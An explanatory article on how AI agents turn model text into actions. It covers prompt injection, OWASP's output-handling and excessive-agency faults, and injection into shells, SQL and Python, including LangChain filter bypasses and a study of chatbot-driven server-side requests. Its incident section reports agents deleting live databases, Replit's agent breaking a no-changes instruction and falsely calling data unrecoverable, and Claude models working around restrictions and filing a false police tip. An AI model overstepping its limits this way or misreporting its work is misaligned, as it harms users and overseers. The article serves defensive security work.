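# Acting on Unchecked Model Output: Removing and Limiting an Agent's Dangerous Capabilities

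## How a model's text becomes an action on a computer

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly uses a language model to choose its next action and then carries it out. The best-known agents are coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which edit files and run commands on a developer's own machine. Others read mail, query databases or operate a web browser. The model produces only text, which the surrounding software turns into commands, file changes and network requests. If nothing checks that text first, a hostile document, a mistake or an action beyond the task can damage anything the program can reach. Developers can limit the damage by removing or narrowing the agent's dangerous capabilities. A capability here is a power that the system grants, such as running code or writing files, not the model's skill. The operating system can enforce these limits regardless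 of what the model writes.

### The agent loop

A language model cannot act on its own. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function from a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a probability distribution over the next token, with no side effects and no lasting state. The model's text takes effect through the harness, the ordinary software around the model that reads its output and runs tools. A tool is a function that the developer makes available, such as one that searches a mailbox or writes a file. For each tool, the developer supplies a schema that contains its name, a plain-language description and the arguments it takes.

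Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the company's documentation for developers, breaks the loop into five steps:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request along with the list of tools.
2. The model's reply contains one or more tool calls, pieces of structured text that each name a tool and supply its arguments.
3. The harness runs each of those tools and records the result.
4. The harness sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the results.
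5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until a reply arrives without a tool call for the harness to run, usually because it holds the final answer.

The model receives a tool's schema and the results of its calls, but never the tool's code. Each result becomes part of the text the model uses to generate its next call, so a file read in one step can influence the command that runs in the next.

Some tools don't follow this division of labour. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and one form of code execution on its own servers, and the developer's harness normally receives only the results. Tools for shell commands, file editing and desktop control run on the developer's side, where the developer's files are.

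*Coding agent fundamentals*, course slides from UT Austin (2026), divides the process into three layers: the model chooses a step, the harness checks policy and routes the call, and the operating system or an outside service does the work. Nothing on the disk changes until the harness runs the tool. The natural place to check the model's output is therefore after the text arrives and before the action starts.

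### One tool call, followed to a file

Take an invented example: a "report agent" that a developer builds to read a company's sales database and save a weekly report. Its harness offers a single tool, `run_shell`, which accepts a line of text and passes it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. After a few rounds of database queries, the model's reply contains this tool call, in the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents:

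```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_07",
  "name": "run_shell",
  "input": {
    "command": "echo 'Week 49 total: 48,210' > /home/dev/reports/week-49.txt"
  }
}
```

So far this is only text, and the reports folder is as it was. The harness parses the reply, finds the name `run_shell` and calls the function that the developer wrote for it. That function starts a shell as a new process and hands over the command. To the shell, the `>` sign means that the output of `echo` should go into the file named after it. If the file does not exist, the shell creates it; if it does, the new line replaces the old contents. Opening the file takes a system call, which is a request from the process to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks whether this process may write there, and if so the file changes. The shell then exits, and the harness sends the model a result:

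```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "call_07",
  "content": "exit status 0"
}
```

The identifier links the result to the call. If the command had failed, the harness could have returned the error message as the content and set the field `is_error` to true. Such a failure does not end the loop. According to Anthropic, its models retry an invalid call two or three times with corrections before stopping.

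A single request can set off many such calls. In an example from the UT Austin slides, one prompt asking Codex CLI for a small bug fix led the agent to start six processes: a text search, two test runs, a comparison of file versions and two code checkers.

The report agent's harness checked only that the reply was well-formed and that a tool called `run_shell` existed. A call with a command to delete the developer's home folder would have passed both checks and been handled the same way.

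### Whose authority the action carries

The damage that second command could do depends on the process that runs it. A process is a running program, and the operating system attaches a user identity to each one. When a process requests a file, the kernel checks this identity against the file's permissions. A process normally passes its identity to any process it starts. The developer logs in and starts the harness, the harness starts a shell, and the shell starts the command, so all three run with the developer's identity. The kernel doesn't record what text led to a command, so it treats one the model wrote the same as one the developer typed.

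This is how coding agents work by default. Claude Code can run any command that its user could, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Li and colleagues compare the arrangement to "ring 0", the processor mode in which a kernel runs without restriction. The comparison overstates the agent's power over the machine, since an ordinary user account cannot read other users' private files or replace the kernel. It is more accurate inside the agent, where the user's request, tool output, file contents and downloaded extensions all enter one model, and an action that follows from any of them runs with the same authority. The agent has no separate identity that an administrator could give fewer permissions.

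Li and colleagues looked in today's agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They found none for 65, most of which were protections. Many of these judgments rest on their reading of documentation and design, and their experiments on three coding agents covered only 25 of the mechanisms. The shared authority is hardly in dispute, because the vendor's documentation describes it.

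Some products check a model's proposed actions before carrying them out. In recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier (a second model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews most actions by default. In another mode, the program asks the user before each file edit or shell command. These checks reduce the number of bad commands that run, but an approved command still runs under the same identity as it would without them.

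An agent's user identity also determines only part of what it can reach. A database server has its own accounts and typically allows or denies a request based on the account whose password the program presents, regardless of who is logged in to the laptop. The agent can therefore reach everything its user identity permits, plus everything unlocked by the passwords and keys it has, including any in files it can read.

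The developer of the report agent gave little thought to any of this. The first version has a shell because one tool then covers querying, arithmetic and saving. It connects to the database through the administrator's account because that password was already in a configuration file. It runs under the developer's own user identity, every Monday morning, with nobody watching. It also works, and the report appears each week. The distance between the task and the grant is large all the same:

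| What the task requires | What the first version has |
|---|---|
| Read the sales tables | A database administrator's account, which can read, change or delete every table and create new accounts |
| Write one file a week in the reports folder | The developer's user identity, which can read and change all the developer's files, including source code and saved keys |
| Run a few fixed queries and add up the results | A shell, which can start any program the developer can start and contact any host the laptop can reach |

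### Prompt injection

The sales database has a column for customers' comments, so every week the model receives text written by strangers. This allows prompt injection, which is text that changes a model's behaviour against the intent of the developer or user. An attacker may type the text directly into the system. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker without access to the system puts the text in something it will process later, such as a web page, an email or a file. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A customer could similarly leave a comment asking the report agent to send a copy of the customer table to an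 outside address. The comment would reach the model in step 4 of the loop, inside an ordinary query result.

The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a command in the database language SQL. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command and the values separately and the database engine never interprets a value as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text before it, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. Developers can train models to favour genuine instructions, label outside text as data, or scan for known attacks. He thinks these measures make injection harder but don't eliminate the vulnerability, which may never be fully fixed. He advises developers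 to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the report agent, that means planning for a stranger who can run shell commands on the developer's laptop and use an administrator's account on the database.

Telling a model to ignore every instruction it reads would not work, because agents depend on some of them. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a tool's documentation rightly changes an agent's behaviour. An agent summarising one bug report may also find that the report depends on another and sensibly summarise both. The researchers distinguish an injection from a welcome adjustment by where the text came from and how much it changes the agent's behaviour. Current agents have trouble establishing where text came from once it is in the conversation.

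### Improper output handling and excessive agency

Prompt injection can cause a model to produce bad output. Whether that output does harm depends on the system around the model. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, names two separate faults that such a system can have. The definitions below come from the 2025 edition of its list for applications built on language models.

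OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers insufficient validation, sanitization and handling of a model's output before it passes to other components. The simplest case is output that goes straight into a shell, as in the report agent. The same problem occurs when output goes into a database query, a web page, a file path or anything else that another program executes or interprets.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output to lead to damaging actions, regardless of what made the model malfunction. This can happen without an attacker, since an invented fact or a vague request can also lead to a harmful deletion. OWASP traces the vulnerability to one or more of three causes.

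*Excessive functionality* means that the agent has functions its task does not need. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents might pick an extension that can also modify and delete them. OWASP's example of an open-ended tool closely matches the report agent. An application has to write output to a file, and its developer gives it a shell, which can also run any other command.

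*Excessive permissions* are rights on other systems that the function doesn't need. A tool meant only to read data may connect to the database through an account that can also insert, update and delete it. The report agent's administrator account has even more rights than that.

*Excessive autonomy* means that an application takes high-impact actions without independent verification or approval, such as deleting a user's documents without asking the user to confirm. The report agent also acts without anyone's approval when it runs on Monday mornings.

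OWASP illustrates all three with an assistant that summarises incoming email. Its mail extension can also send messages, and a malicious email causes the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this by choosing an extension that only reads mail, by logging in with read-only rights, or by having the user press "send" on every message.

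Either fault can occur without the other. One harness might pass unchecked commands to a shell on an empty, disconnected machine that its owner wipes after each run. It handles output poorly, but a bad command can do little damage there. Another harness might validate every argument carefully but give a function for deleting tables to an agent that only writes reports. A valid call can then delete the wrong table. Checking the text more closely helps in the first system but does little in the second, which should not offer the function at all.

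OWASP issued a new edition of the list in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, with the same three causes. Improper output handling fell from fifth to last. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, says it fell because the other risks have become more urgent, not because output handling has improved. The ranking mostly measures professional concern, because a vote among practitioners counted for three quarters of it and a record of 6,639 classified incidents for the rest.

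Overreliance is a separate problem, which OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* defines as users placing too much trust in a model's content and failing to verify it. The harm depends on a person believing the output. If the report agent saves a total of 48,210 when the true figure is 42,810, a manager may order stock based on the wrong total even though every command ran as intended and every permission was correct. Somebody might have caught the error by comparing the total with the database, but tighter permissions would not have prevented it. The distinction is less clear when another program reads the wrong figure, and the 2026 edition's definition of misinformation includes false output that influences an automated workflow or an agent's action.

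## When model output reaches a program that executes it

Improper output handling is most dangerous when the output goes to an interpreter, which is any program that treats text as instructions, such as a shell, a database engine, a web browser or Python. Injection happens when an interpreter reads part of a text as instructions when it should have been treated as data. Prompt injection often leads to this older attack. A malicious document changes what the model writes, and the harness passes the result to a shell or a database without checking it.

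Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, trace this chain through eight familiar attacks on web applications. They argue that the model usually gives an attacker a new route to an existing vulnerability, in a component that would have been unsafe with any untrusted input. They cite documented cases for five and work out the other three by analogy.

### How data becomes an instruction

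Suppose the developer of the report agent adds a function that totals one customer's purchases. The model supplies the name, and the function joins it into a query:

```python
query = "SELECT SUM(amount) FROM sales WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
```

This works for Lopez, but the apostrophe in O'Brien ends the quoted text after the O. The database engine then tries to parse `Brien` as SQL, and the query fails with an error. Someone could instead choose a name in which the text after the apostrophe is valid SQL, and the engine would run it with all the rights of the administrator's account. The engine receives a single string, and nothing in it shows which characters the developer wrote and which came from the model.

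A parameterised query keeps them apart:

```python
db.execute("SELECT SUM(amount) FROM sales WHERE customer = ?", [name])
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the name in the command, and the name is sent separately, so O'Brien is now handled like any other customer's name. This works for any name the model might supply, and the developer did not have to recognise an attack.

### The main interpreters and their defences

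Different interpreters give special meaning to different characters, so each interpreter needs its own defence. OWASP advises developers to treat the model like any other user, validate its output, and encode that output for the place where the application will use it.

A *shell* treats a semicolon as the end of one command and the start of another. The usual defence is for the harness to bypass the shell and start one fixed program with a list of arguments, in which a semicolon is just a character. The harness still has to check for arguments that the program would read as options. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a vulnerability involving semicolons that the security company Snyk documented as CVE-2025-5277, its number in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A server that connected coding assistants to Amazon's cloud had a tool for running Amazon's command-line program, but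 the tool would also run a second command after a semicolon. An attacker could leave a note in a code repository telling the assistant to add such a command to every call. When the developer later asked for a list of storage buckets, the extra command would also run, with the server's permissions.

Python can execute text through functions such as `exec` and `eval`. Unlike a database query, which can take data separately as parameters, these functions treat all the text they receive as code. A developer who needs only data from the model can ask for it in a format such as JSON and parse the reply without executing it.

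In a file path, two dots mean the folder above. If a function joins a file name from the model to the path of the reports folder, a name containing enough of these dots can lead to any file the process can access, which is called path traversal. The defence is path normalisation, in which the function works out the final location, following any links to other files, and then checks that it is still inside the reports folder.

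A *browser* treats an angle bracket as the start of an HTML tag, and some tags run scripts. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into a page, and the script acts with the login of whoever is viewing it. Encoding the output makes the browser display the bracket instead of starting a tag. A content security policy adds a second barrier by limiting which scripts the browser may run. In a 2024 case that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount, the researcher Johann Rehberger asked DeepSeek's chatbot to decode a scrambled string. The decoded reply was HTML, and the chat page ran the script inside it, which could read the user's login token. PointGuard AI's *OpenCode AI UI Turns Chat Output Into Code (CVE-2026-22813)* reports the same kind of flaw in the web interface of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The interface displayed model output without cleaning the HTML, so a script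 could run there and then run commands on the user's machine. Researchers disclosed the flaw in January 2026, and PointGuard AI knew of no confirmed attacks.

*Template engines* fill in the blanks in emails and web pages, and many can also evaluate expressions. This is dangerous when an application uses the model's reply as the template itself. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an application that did this with Jinja2, a Python template engine, so a reply could run operating-system commands. A safe application inserts the reply as a value into a template that the developer wrote.

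*Server-side requests* are a risk when a server fetches any address it receives, because the server can often reach services that outsiders cannot, such as an administration page that accepts connections only from the same machine. Exploiting this access is called server-side request forgery. The application should build the address itself from a validated identifier and refuse local and private addresses, including those in redirects.

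Schema validation supports all these defences. It checks that a call has the expected fields, types and ranges, for example that a week number is a whole number from 1 to 53. It does not check whether the user is allowed to use that value. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a chatbot that looked up orders by number. Anyone who entered another customer's order number could get that customer's email and delivery address, because the application never checked whose order it was. Schema validation also achieves little when a field accepts free text. The report agent's `run_shell` takes a string, so any shell command would pass validation.

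### What OWASP's 2026 edition adds

OWASP's new list (2026) keeps the core of the 2025 definition but applies it to more programs. Both Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* describe two additions, each involving software that appears only to display text.

The terminal, the window in which a developer types commands and reads the results, is one program that can act on model output. Terminals and some code editors interpret escape sequences, which are runs of characters beginning with an invisible control character. According to MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, these sequences can move the cursor, clear the screen or create a fake prompt, and in some terminals they can execute code. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* reported in 2024 that many language models can produce the control character. If the report agent prints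 its summary in a terminal, the harness should first remove control characters.

The other addition covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output. A chat window may load an image as soon as a reply contains its address. If a prompt injection causes the model to put customer data in that address, the data leaves the company when the window requests the image. This can happen even if the agent has no tool for sending anything. Loading images only from approved hosts prevents this leak.

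Respan (2026) reports that the OWASP entry has been extended further, to insecure code that coding assistants generate at scale. The 2025 entry already included a scenario about such code. Such code fits the definition less well than the other cases, because the interpreter is meant to run it and the fault is in the program itself. Encoding cannot fix that fault, so someone has to review or test the code. According to Respan, OWASP covers checks on model input separately, in its entry on prompt injection.

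### TicketOracle: a rule in the prompt

Developers sometimes put a restriction in the model's instructions instead of the application's code. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested this in April 2026 with TicketOracle, a web application they built, whose chatbot answers questions about concerts. The model has one tool, which fetches any web address and returns the response. An administration service on the same server can list and delete users. It accepts connections only from that server, but the tool can connect to it because the tool runs there too.

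Four of the five attacks came straight through the chat, with the attacker supplying the internal address:

- *Port probing* used the chatbot to find out which services were running on the server.
- *Data leak* fetched the list of users with their phone numbers and addresses.
- *State change* deleted a user or an event.
- *Blind request* also changed data, but through a page that returned nothing, so the researchers had to check the server's log to see if it had worked.

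The fifth attack used instructions planted in a concert review. The model read the review when another user asked an ordinary question about the concert.

The researchers tried each attack ten times on each of seven models with an ordinary prompt, then with a "hardened" prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. The tool itself still accepted any address. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of ten.

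| Model | Port probing | Data leak | State change | Blind request | Planted review, ordinary prompt | Planted review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
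| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first four columns show results with the ordinary prompt. The hardened prompt stopped all four of those attacks on every model. It also protected GPT-oss against the planted review, but not Llama, where successes rose from six to ten. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian think the hardening amplified the attack on Llama. Their data cannot establish this because they also changed the attack, adding a false notice to the review that the list of permitted addresses had grown.

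The ten attempts took place in one conversation, so they are not independent. Claude's refusals grew shorter over the attempts, which suggests that earlier replies influenced later ones. A score of ten is therefore weaker evidence than ten separate conversations would provide. The differences between models are still large, and the apparent seriousness of the request does not fully explain them. Gemini, for example, refused every port probe but carried out all ten deletions.

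With the same unsafe tool, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from none to nearly all, depending on the model. A developer who relied on the model's refusals would have to test again whenever the model changed. If the tool accepted only an event identifier and built the address in code, none of these prompts could direct it to the administration service. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend this design, along with network rules that block internal destinations.

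### When the model writes the whole query

In TicketOracle, the application needed only a value from the model, and code can restrict a value. The report agent's first version asks for much more. Its model writes entire SQL queries, which the harness passes to the database through the shell. On a normal Monday, one of them might be:

```sql
SELECT region, SUM(amount) FROM sales WHERE week = 49 GROUP BY region;
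```

The model could just as easily produce this:

```sql
DELETE FROM sales WHERE week = 49;
```

Both statements are valid SQL, and the administrator's account has permission to run either. Passing the number 49 as a parameter could protect that value, but the danger is in the word `DELETE`, which the model also generated. Passing the entire query as a parameter would not work either, because the engine would treat it as text and run nothing.

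OWASP's 2025 entry recommends parameterised queries for all database operations involving model output. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that these queries are necessary for values but insufficient when the model writes the structure of the query. They suggest a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables, and a check that parses the query and rejects destructive operations. The check needs care because in some databases a `SELECT` can call a function that changes data. A read-only account is more robust because the database engine applies its restrictions while running the query, but it can still expose any table that the account may read.

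An attacker doesn't need to know SQL to exploit an application that runs model-written queries. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount a study by Pedro and colleagues in which a chatbot's database account had access to every table. When asked in plain English for the contents of the users table, the model wrote the query and the application ran it. Prompt injection could also defeat instructions in the prompt against destructive commands. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models without success, but they did not try to optimise the attacks, and the database account would have had the same access if one had worked.

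### The LangChain filters

Python is even harder to check than SQL, as LangChain's history shows. LangChain is an open-source library for building applications on language models. One of its early components, LLMMathChain, answered math questions by having the model write Python and then running that code with `exec`. In April 2023, MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) recorded that attackers could use prompt injection to execute arbitrary code through this component in versions up to 0.0.131. The record gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

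LangChain's developers replaced the `exec` call with NumExpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions. The component now prompts the model for a formula instead of a program, which is enough for arithmetic.

A related component, PALChain, continued to run model-written Python because its purpose was to solve problems by writing programs. It also had a vulnerability, CVE-2023-36258, and LangChain's developers responded by adding a filter. According to researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, the filter parsed the model's code into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the program. It could then reject any `import` statement, which loads extra Python modules, and any call to the functions `system`, `exec`, `execfile` or `eval`.

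The filter missed a built-in Python function that loads a module when given its name as text. A call to it is not an `import` statement, and the function was not on the list of forbidden functions. Code that used it passed the filter, loaded a module for starting other programs and ran commands on the server. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) describes the new flaw as a bypass of the earlier fix. Palo Alto Networks reported it on 1 September 2023, and LangChain published a warning the next day. The developers then extended the list.

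In 2024 another entry in the catalogue, CVE-2024-27444, described ways to bypass the longer list too, using attributes that Python objects carry by default. Later that year, LangChain's experimental package began to require developers to opt in before using tools that run Python. This makes the risk explicit, but running the code is no safer. LangChain 1.0, released in October 2025, moved the mathematics component into a separate package for older code.

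Palo Alto Networks found a second flaw in LangChain at around the same time. A component for reading websites would fetch every address in a site map, including addresses inside a company's own network. The developers added a way to list the permitted domains. This flaw was much easier to fix than the first because a web address contains its destination, which code can compare with a list. A Python program can construct a function's name while it runs, so a search of the program's text may not find it.

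### LLMSmith and the spread of the flaw

The problem extended beyond LangChain. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) looked for remote code execution (RCE) vulnerabilities, flaws that let an outsider run code on someone else's machine. Their tool, LLMSmith, examined the source code of 11 frameworks for building applications on language models. It traced chains of calls from the functions that application developers use to dangerous ones such as `exec`. It found 51 possible chains in about 20 seconds, with a false-positive rate of 13.7%.

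After checking which chains an attacker could exploit, the researchers reported 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one let an attacker read and write arbitrary files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17, and 13 received CVE numbers. These counts come from the final version of the study; earlier drafts gave smaller ones.

The researchers then collected 51 applications that might be affected. They found some by searching public code for the vulnerable functions and others by searching app markets for similar descriptions. They attacked the applications with prompts, including tests to distinguish real command output from output the model had invented. The attacks succeeded on 17 applications, 16 through remote code execution and one through SQL injection.

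The researchers selected applications that seemed likely to be vulnerable, so one in three is not an estimate for applications in general. The other 34 were not necessarily safe, since randomness in the model's replies could also make an attack fail.

New cases of the same flaw continue to appear. *Four CVEs in a week, all the same shape*, by a developer writing as ATHelper, lists four that entered the US vulnerability database between 4 and 6 May 2026. In each, an application did not recheck a model's output before passing it to a program such as a database engine, a shell or a browser.

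### Why checking a program is harder than checking data

The difference between the fixes that worked and the filters that failed can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. Escaping and parameters work when text should remain data.
2. An agent that runs code asks the model for instructions.
3. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is harmful.

If these are true, no check of the text alone can guarantee the safety of an agent that runs whatever program its model writes.

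Escaping and parameters keep data from being treated as instructions if the developer chooses the right defence for the interpreter. The data can still be harmful, as the chatbot that gave out other customers' addresses shows, so checking text is not enough.

Coding agents are designed to request instructions from a model and execute them. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises developers never to execute a model's output automatically, but a coding agent that followed this advice could not run its own tests. The premise that agents ask for instructions is much weaker for other agents. The report agent needs the results of a few fixed queries, and it receives programs from its model only because the developer gave it a shell. The argument is a reason to change the design of an agent like this.

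The third premise rests on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No checker can always tell whether a program will take a harmful action, such as deleting the reports folder. For any program P, a programmer could write a second program that first runs P in a simulation, where it cannot touch real files, and then deletes the folder. The second program deletes the folder if and only if P finishes, so a checker that could always predict the deletion could also tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

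Useful checks are still possible despite the theorem. A checker can reject every program that it cannot prove safe, but it will then reject many harmless ones too. This is a serious problem for Python, where so much can depend on values that exist only while the program runs. Because real computers have finite memory, a checker could in principle settle the question by examining every possible state, but there are far too many. A second model that reviews commands can often be right, but it cannot guarantee that its judgments are correct.

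A stronger reply is that developers can restrict the language. The theorem applies to languages that can express any computation, but an arithmetic formula with no loops, imports or function calls is simple enough to check completely. If a task needs only such formulas, as the one handled by LangChain's mathematics component did, the third premise does not apply. But the software that evaluates the language must enforce the restriction. NumExpr used Python's `eval` internally, and another 2023 entry, CVE-2023-39631, describes how an attacker could run arbitrary code in LangChain through NumExpr. NumExpr's developers later added a check on the expressions it accepts.

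Knowing exactly what a program would do is not always enough to decide whether to run it. The same command to delete last year's sales records might be part of an approved clean-up or a disastrous mistake. That depends on what the user authorised, which may not be clear from the program's text.

A system can still limit a program as it runs. In OWASP's announcement of its 2026 list (OWASP, 2026), founder Steve Wilson advises developers to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to put enforceable controls around what it can access and do. The kernel can provide some of these controls without analysing the program, because it only has to check whether a process may open a given file.

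## How unchecked actions cause harm: attacks, mistakes and exceeding the task

The report agent's model could write a statement that deletes week 49 from the sales table for three reasons. In an attack, a customer plants an instruction in a comment and the model follows it. In a mistake, the model writes a command to clear a temporary copy of the table but names the live one. The agent could also exceed its task by deleting what look like duplicate rows when asked only for a total.

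An agent may delete database rows because of an attack, because it made a mistake, or because it exceeded its task. In each case, the database receives the same statement from the same account, and the same rows disappear. The cause still matters when a developer chooses a defence. A scanner for hostile instructions can't prevent a mistake, because there is no hostile text to find. A more accurate model may mix up fewer tables and still do things that nobody asked for. Removing the account's permission to delete rows prevents the deletion in all three cases.

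### Attacks and the confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in a 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*. A company that sold time on shared computers let customers run a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost its billing records.

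A confused deputy is a program that someone else induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. Hardy's compiler had two sources of authority, its own and the customer's, and no way to specify which one applied to a particular write. Hardy's remedy was for the customer to give the compiler the right to write to a file along with the file's name, which a customer without that right could not do.

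The report agent is in a similar position. A customer who writes a comment has no database account, but the agent has an administrator account. The compiler at least received the file name as a separate argument from a known customer, whereas an agent's harness cannot easily determine whether a tool call reflects the developer's request or the stranger's comment. OWASP describes another deputy with too much authority, an extension that should read only the current user's documents but connects through an account with access to everyone's.

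An attack of this kind reached users of Cline, an open-source coding agent, in February 2026. Cline's developers used a second AI agent, which could run shell commands, to sort bug reports that anyone could file. On 9 February the security researcher Adnan Khan warned publicly that an attacker could put instructions to the sorting agent in a bug report and then obtain the keys for publishing new versions of Cline. On 17 February somebody used such a key to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent, on users' computers. According to Khan, the key came from an attack on the sorting agent.

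Users downloaded that version about 4,000 times in roughly eight hours. Cline's developers then released a clean version and revoked the key, but anyone who had installed the compromised one had to remove OpenClaw themselves. OpenClaw is not malware, so the attack did much less damage than the same key would have allowed.

Attackers can also run an agent of their own. Claw Times, a news site, summarises a case in which attackers used Claude to help break into Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and January 2026. The operation exposed about 150 GB of tax and voter data. The agent was working for the people who controlled it and had not been tricked into misusing its access, so tighter permissions on the agencies' own agents would not have stopped the attack.

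### Mistakes

In July 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test copy and destroyed it, as Antipov reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026). The title quotes the agent's message afterwards, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." The agent had unrestricted permissions, and backups restored only part of the data. Deleting a test database is routine in software development, so the command's only error may have been its target.

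A better-known case, from July 2025, involved Replit's coding agent. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with it and had told it to make no further changes without permission. The agent had write access to the live database and deleted it, including records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,100 companies. It then reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

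The Replit deletion also broke an explicit instruction, so it could equally count as exceeding the task. The agent made a further mistake when it said the data could not be recovered. An agent's account of the damage is model output like any other, and accepting this one might have led Lemkin to give up on the data.

An agent can delete data so quickly that a person watching the screen has almost no chance to intervene. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running a Claude Opus model, wiped the database of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. The company lost three months of customer data, according to Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*. Its founder, Jer Crane, blamed Cursor and the model, while many people online blamed Crane.

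A command can also affect files outside the folder it names. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns junctions, a Windows feature that makes one folder point to another. If a program follows a junction while emptying a folder, it also deletes files in the folder the junction points to. A reviewer who read only the command would see only the first folder's name.

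### Exceeding the task

An agent exceeds its task when it does something its user or developer did not authorise, without being prompted by an attacker or confusing one target with another. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes such actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects in the real world.

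Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that Anthropic classes most of these behaviours as "persistence". Anthropic uses the term for cases where Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

The most widely reported case took place on 18 July 2026. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model submitted a tip claiming that the writer remembered seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

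The agent had access to the live internet and could submit forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the agent's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. A list of forbidden actions leaves every other action available, including ones the developer never thought of. Whether the agent broke a rule is therefore arguable, but nobody had asked it to give the police false evidence.

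The police learned of the tip only on 7 October, 81 days after the agent sent it, when Anthropic told them. They found it marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for the delay. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

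### Kinds of harm, and whether anyone can undo them

Security engineers usually sort harm by whether it affects the secrecy of data (which they call confidentiality), its integrity or its availability. An agent can cause all three, depending on the systems it can reach. The report agent's first version could do any of the following:

| What suffers | Example with the report agent | Can the company undo it? |
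|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality: only the right people can see the data | It sends the customer table to an outside address | No. The company can change a leaked password, but it cannot take back a customer's home address |
| Integrity: the data are correct and complete | It changes the amounts in the sales table | Yes, if somebody notices and a correct copy survives |
| Availability: people can use the data when they need them | It deletes the sales table | Yes, if a usable backup exists, though the company still loses working time |

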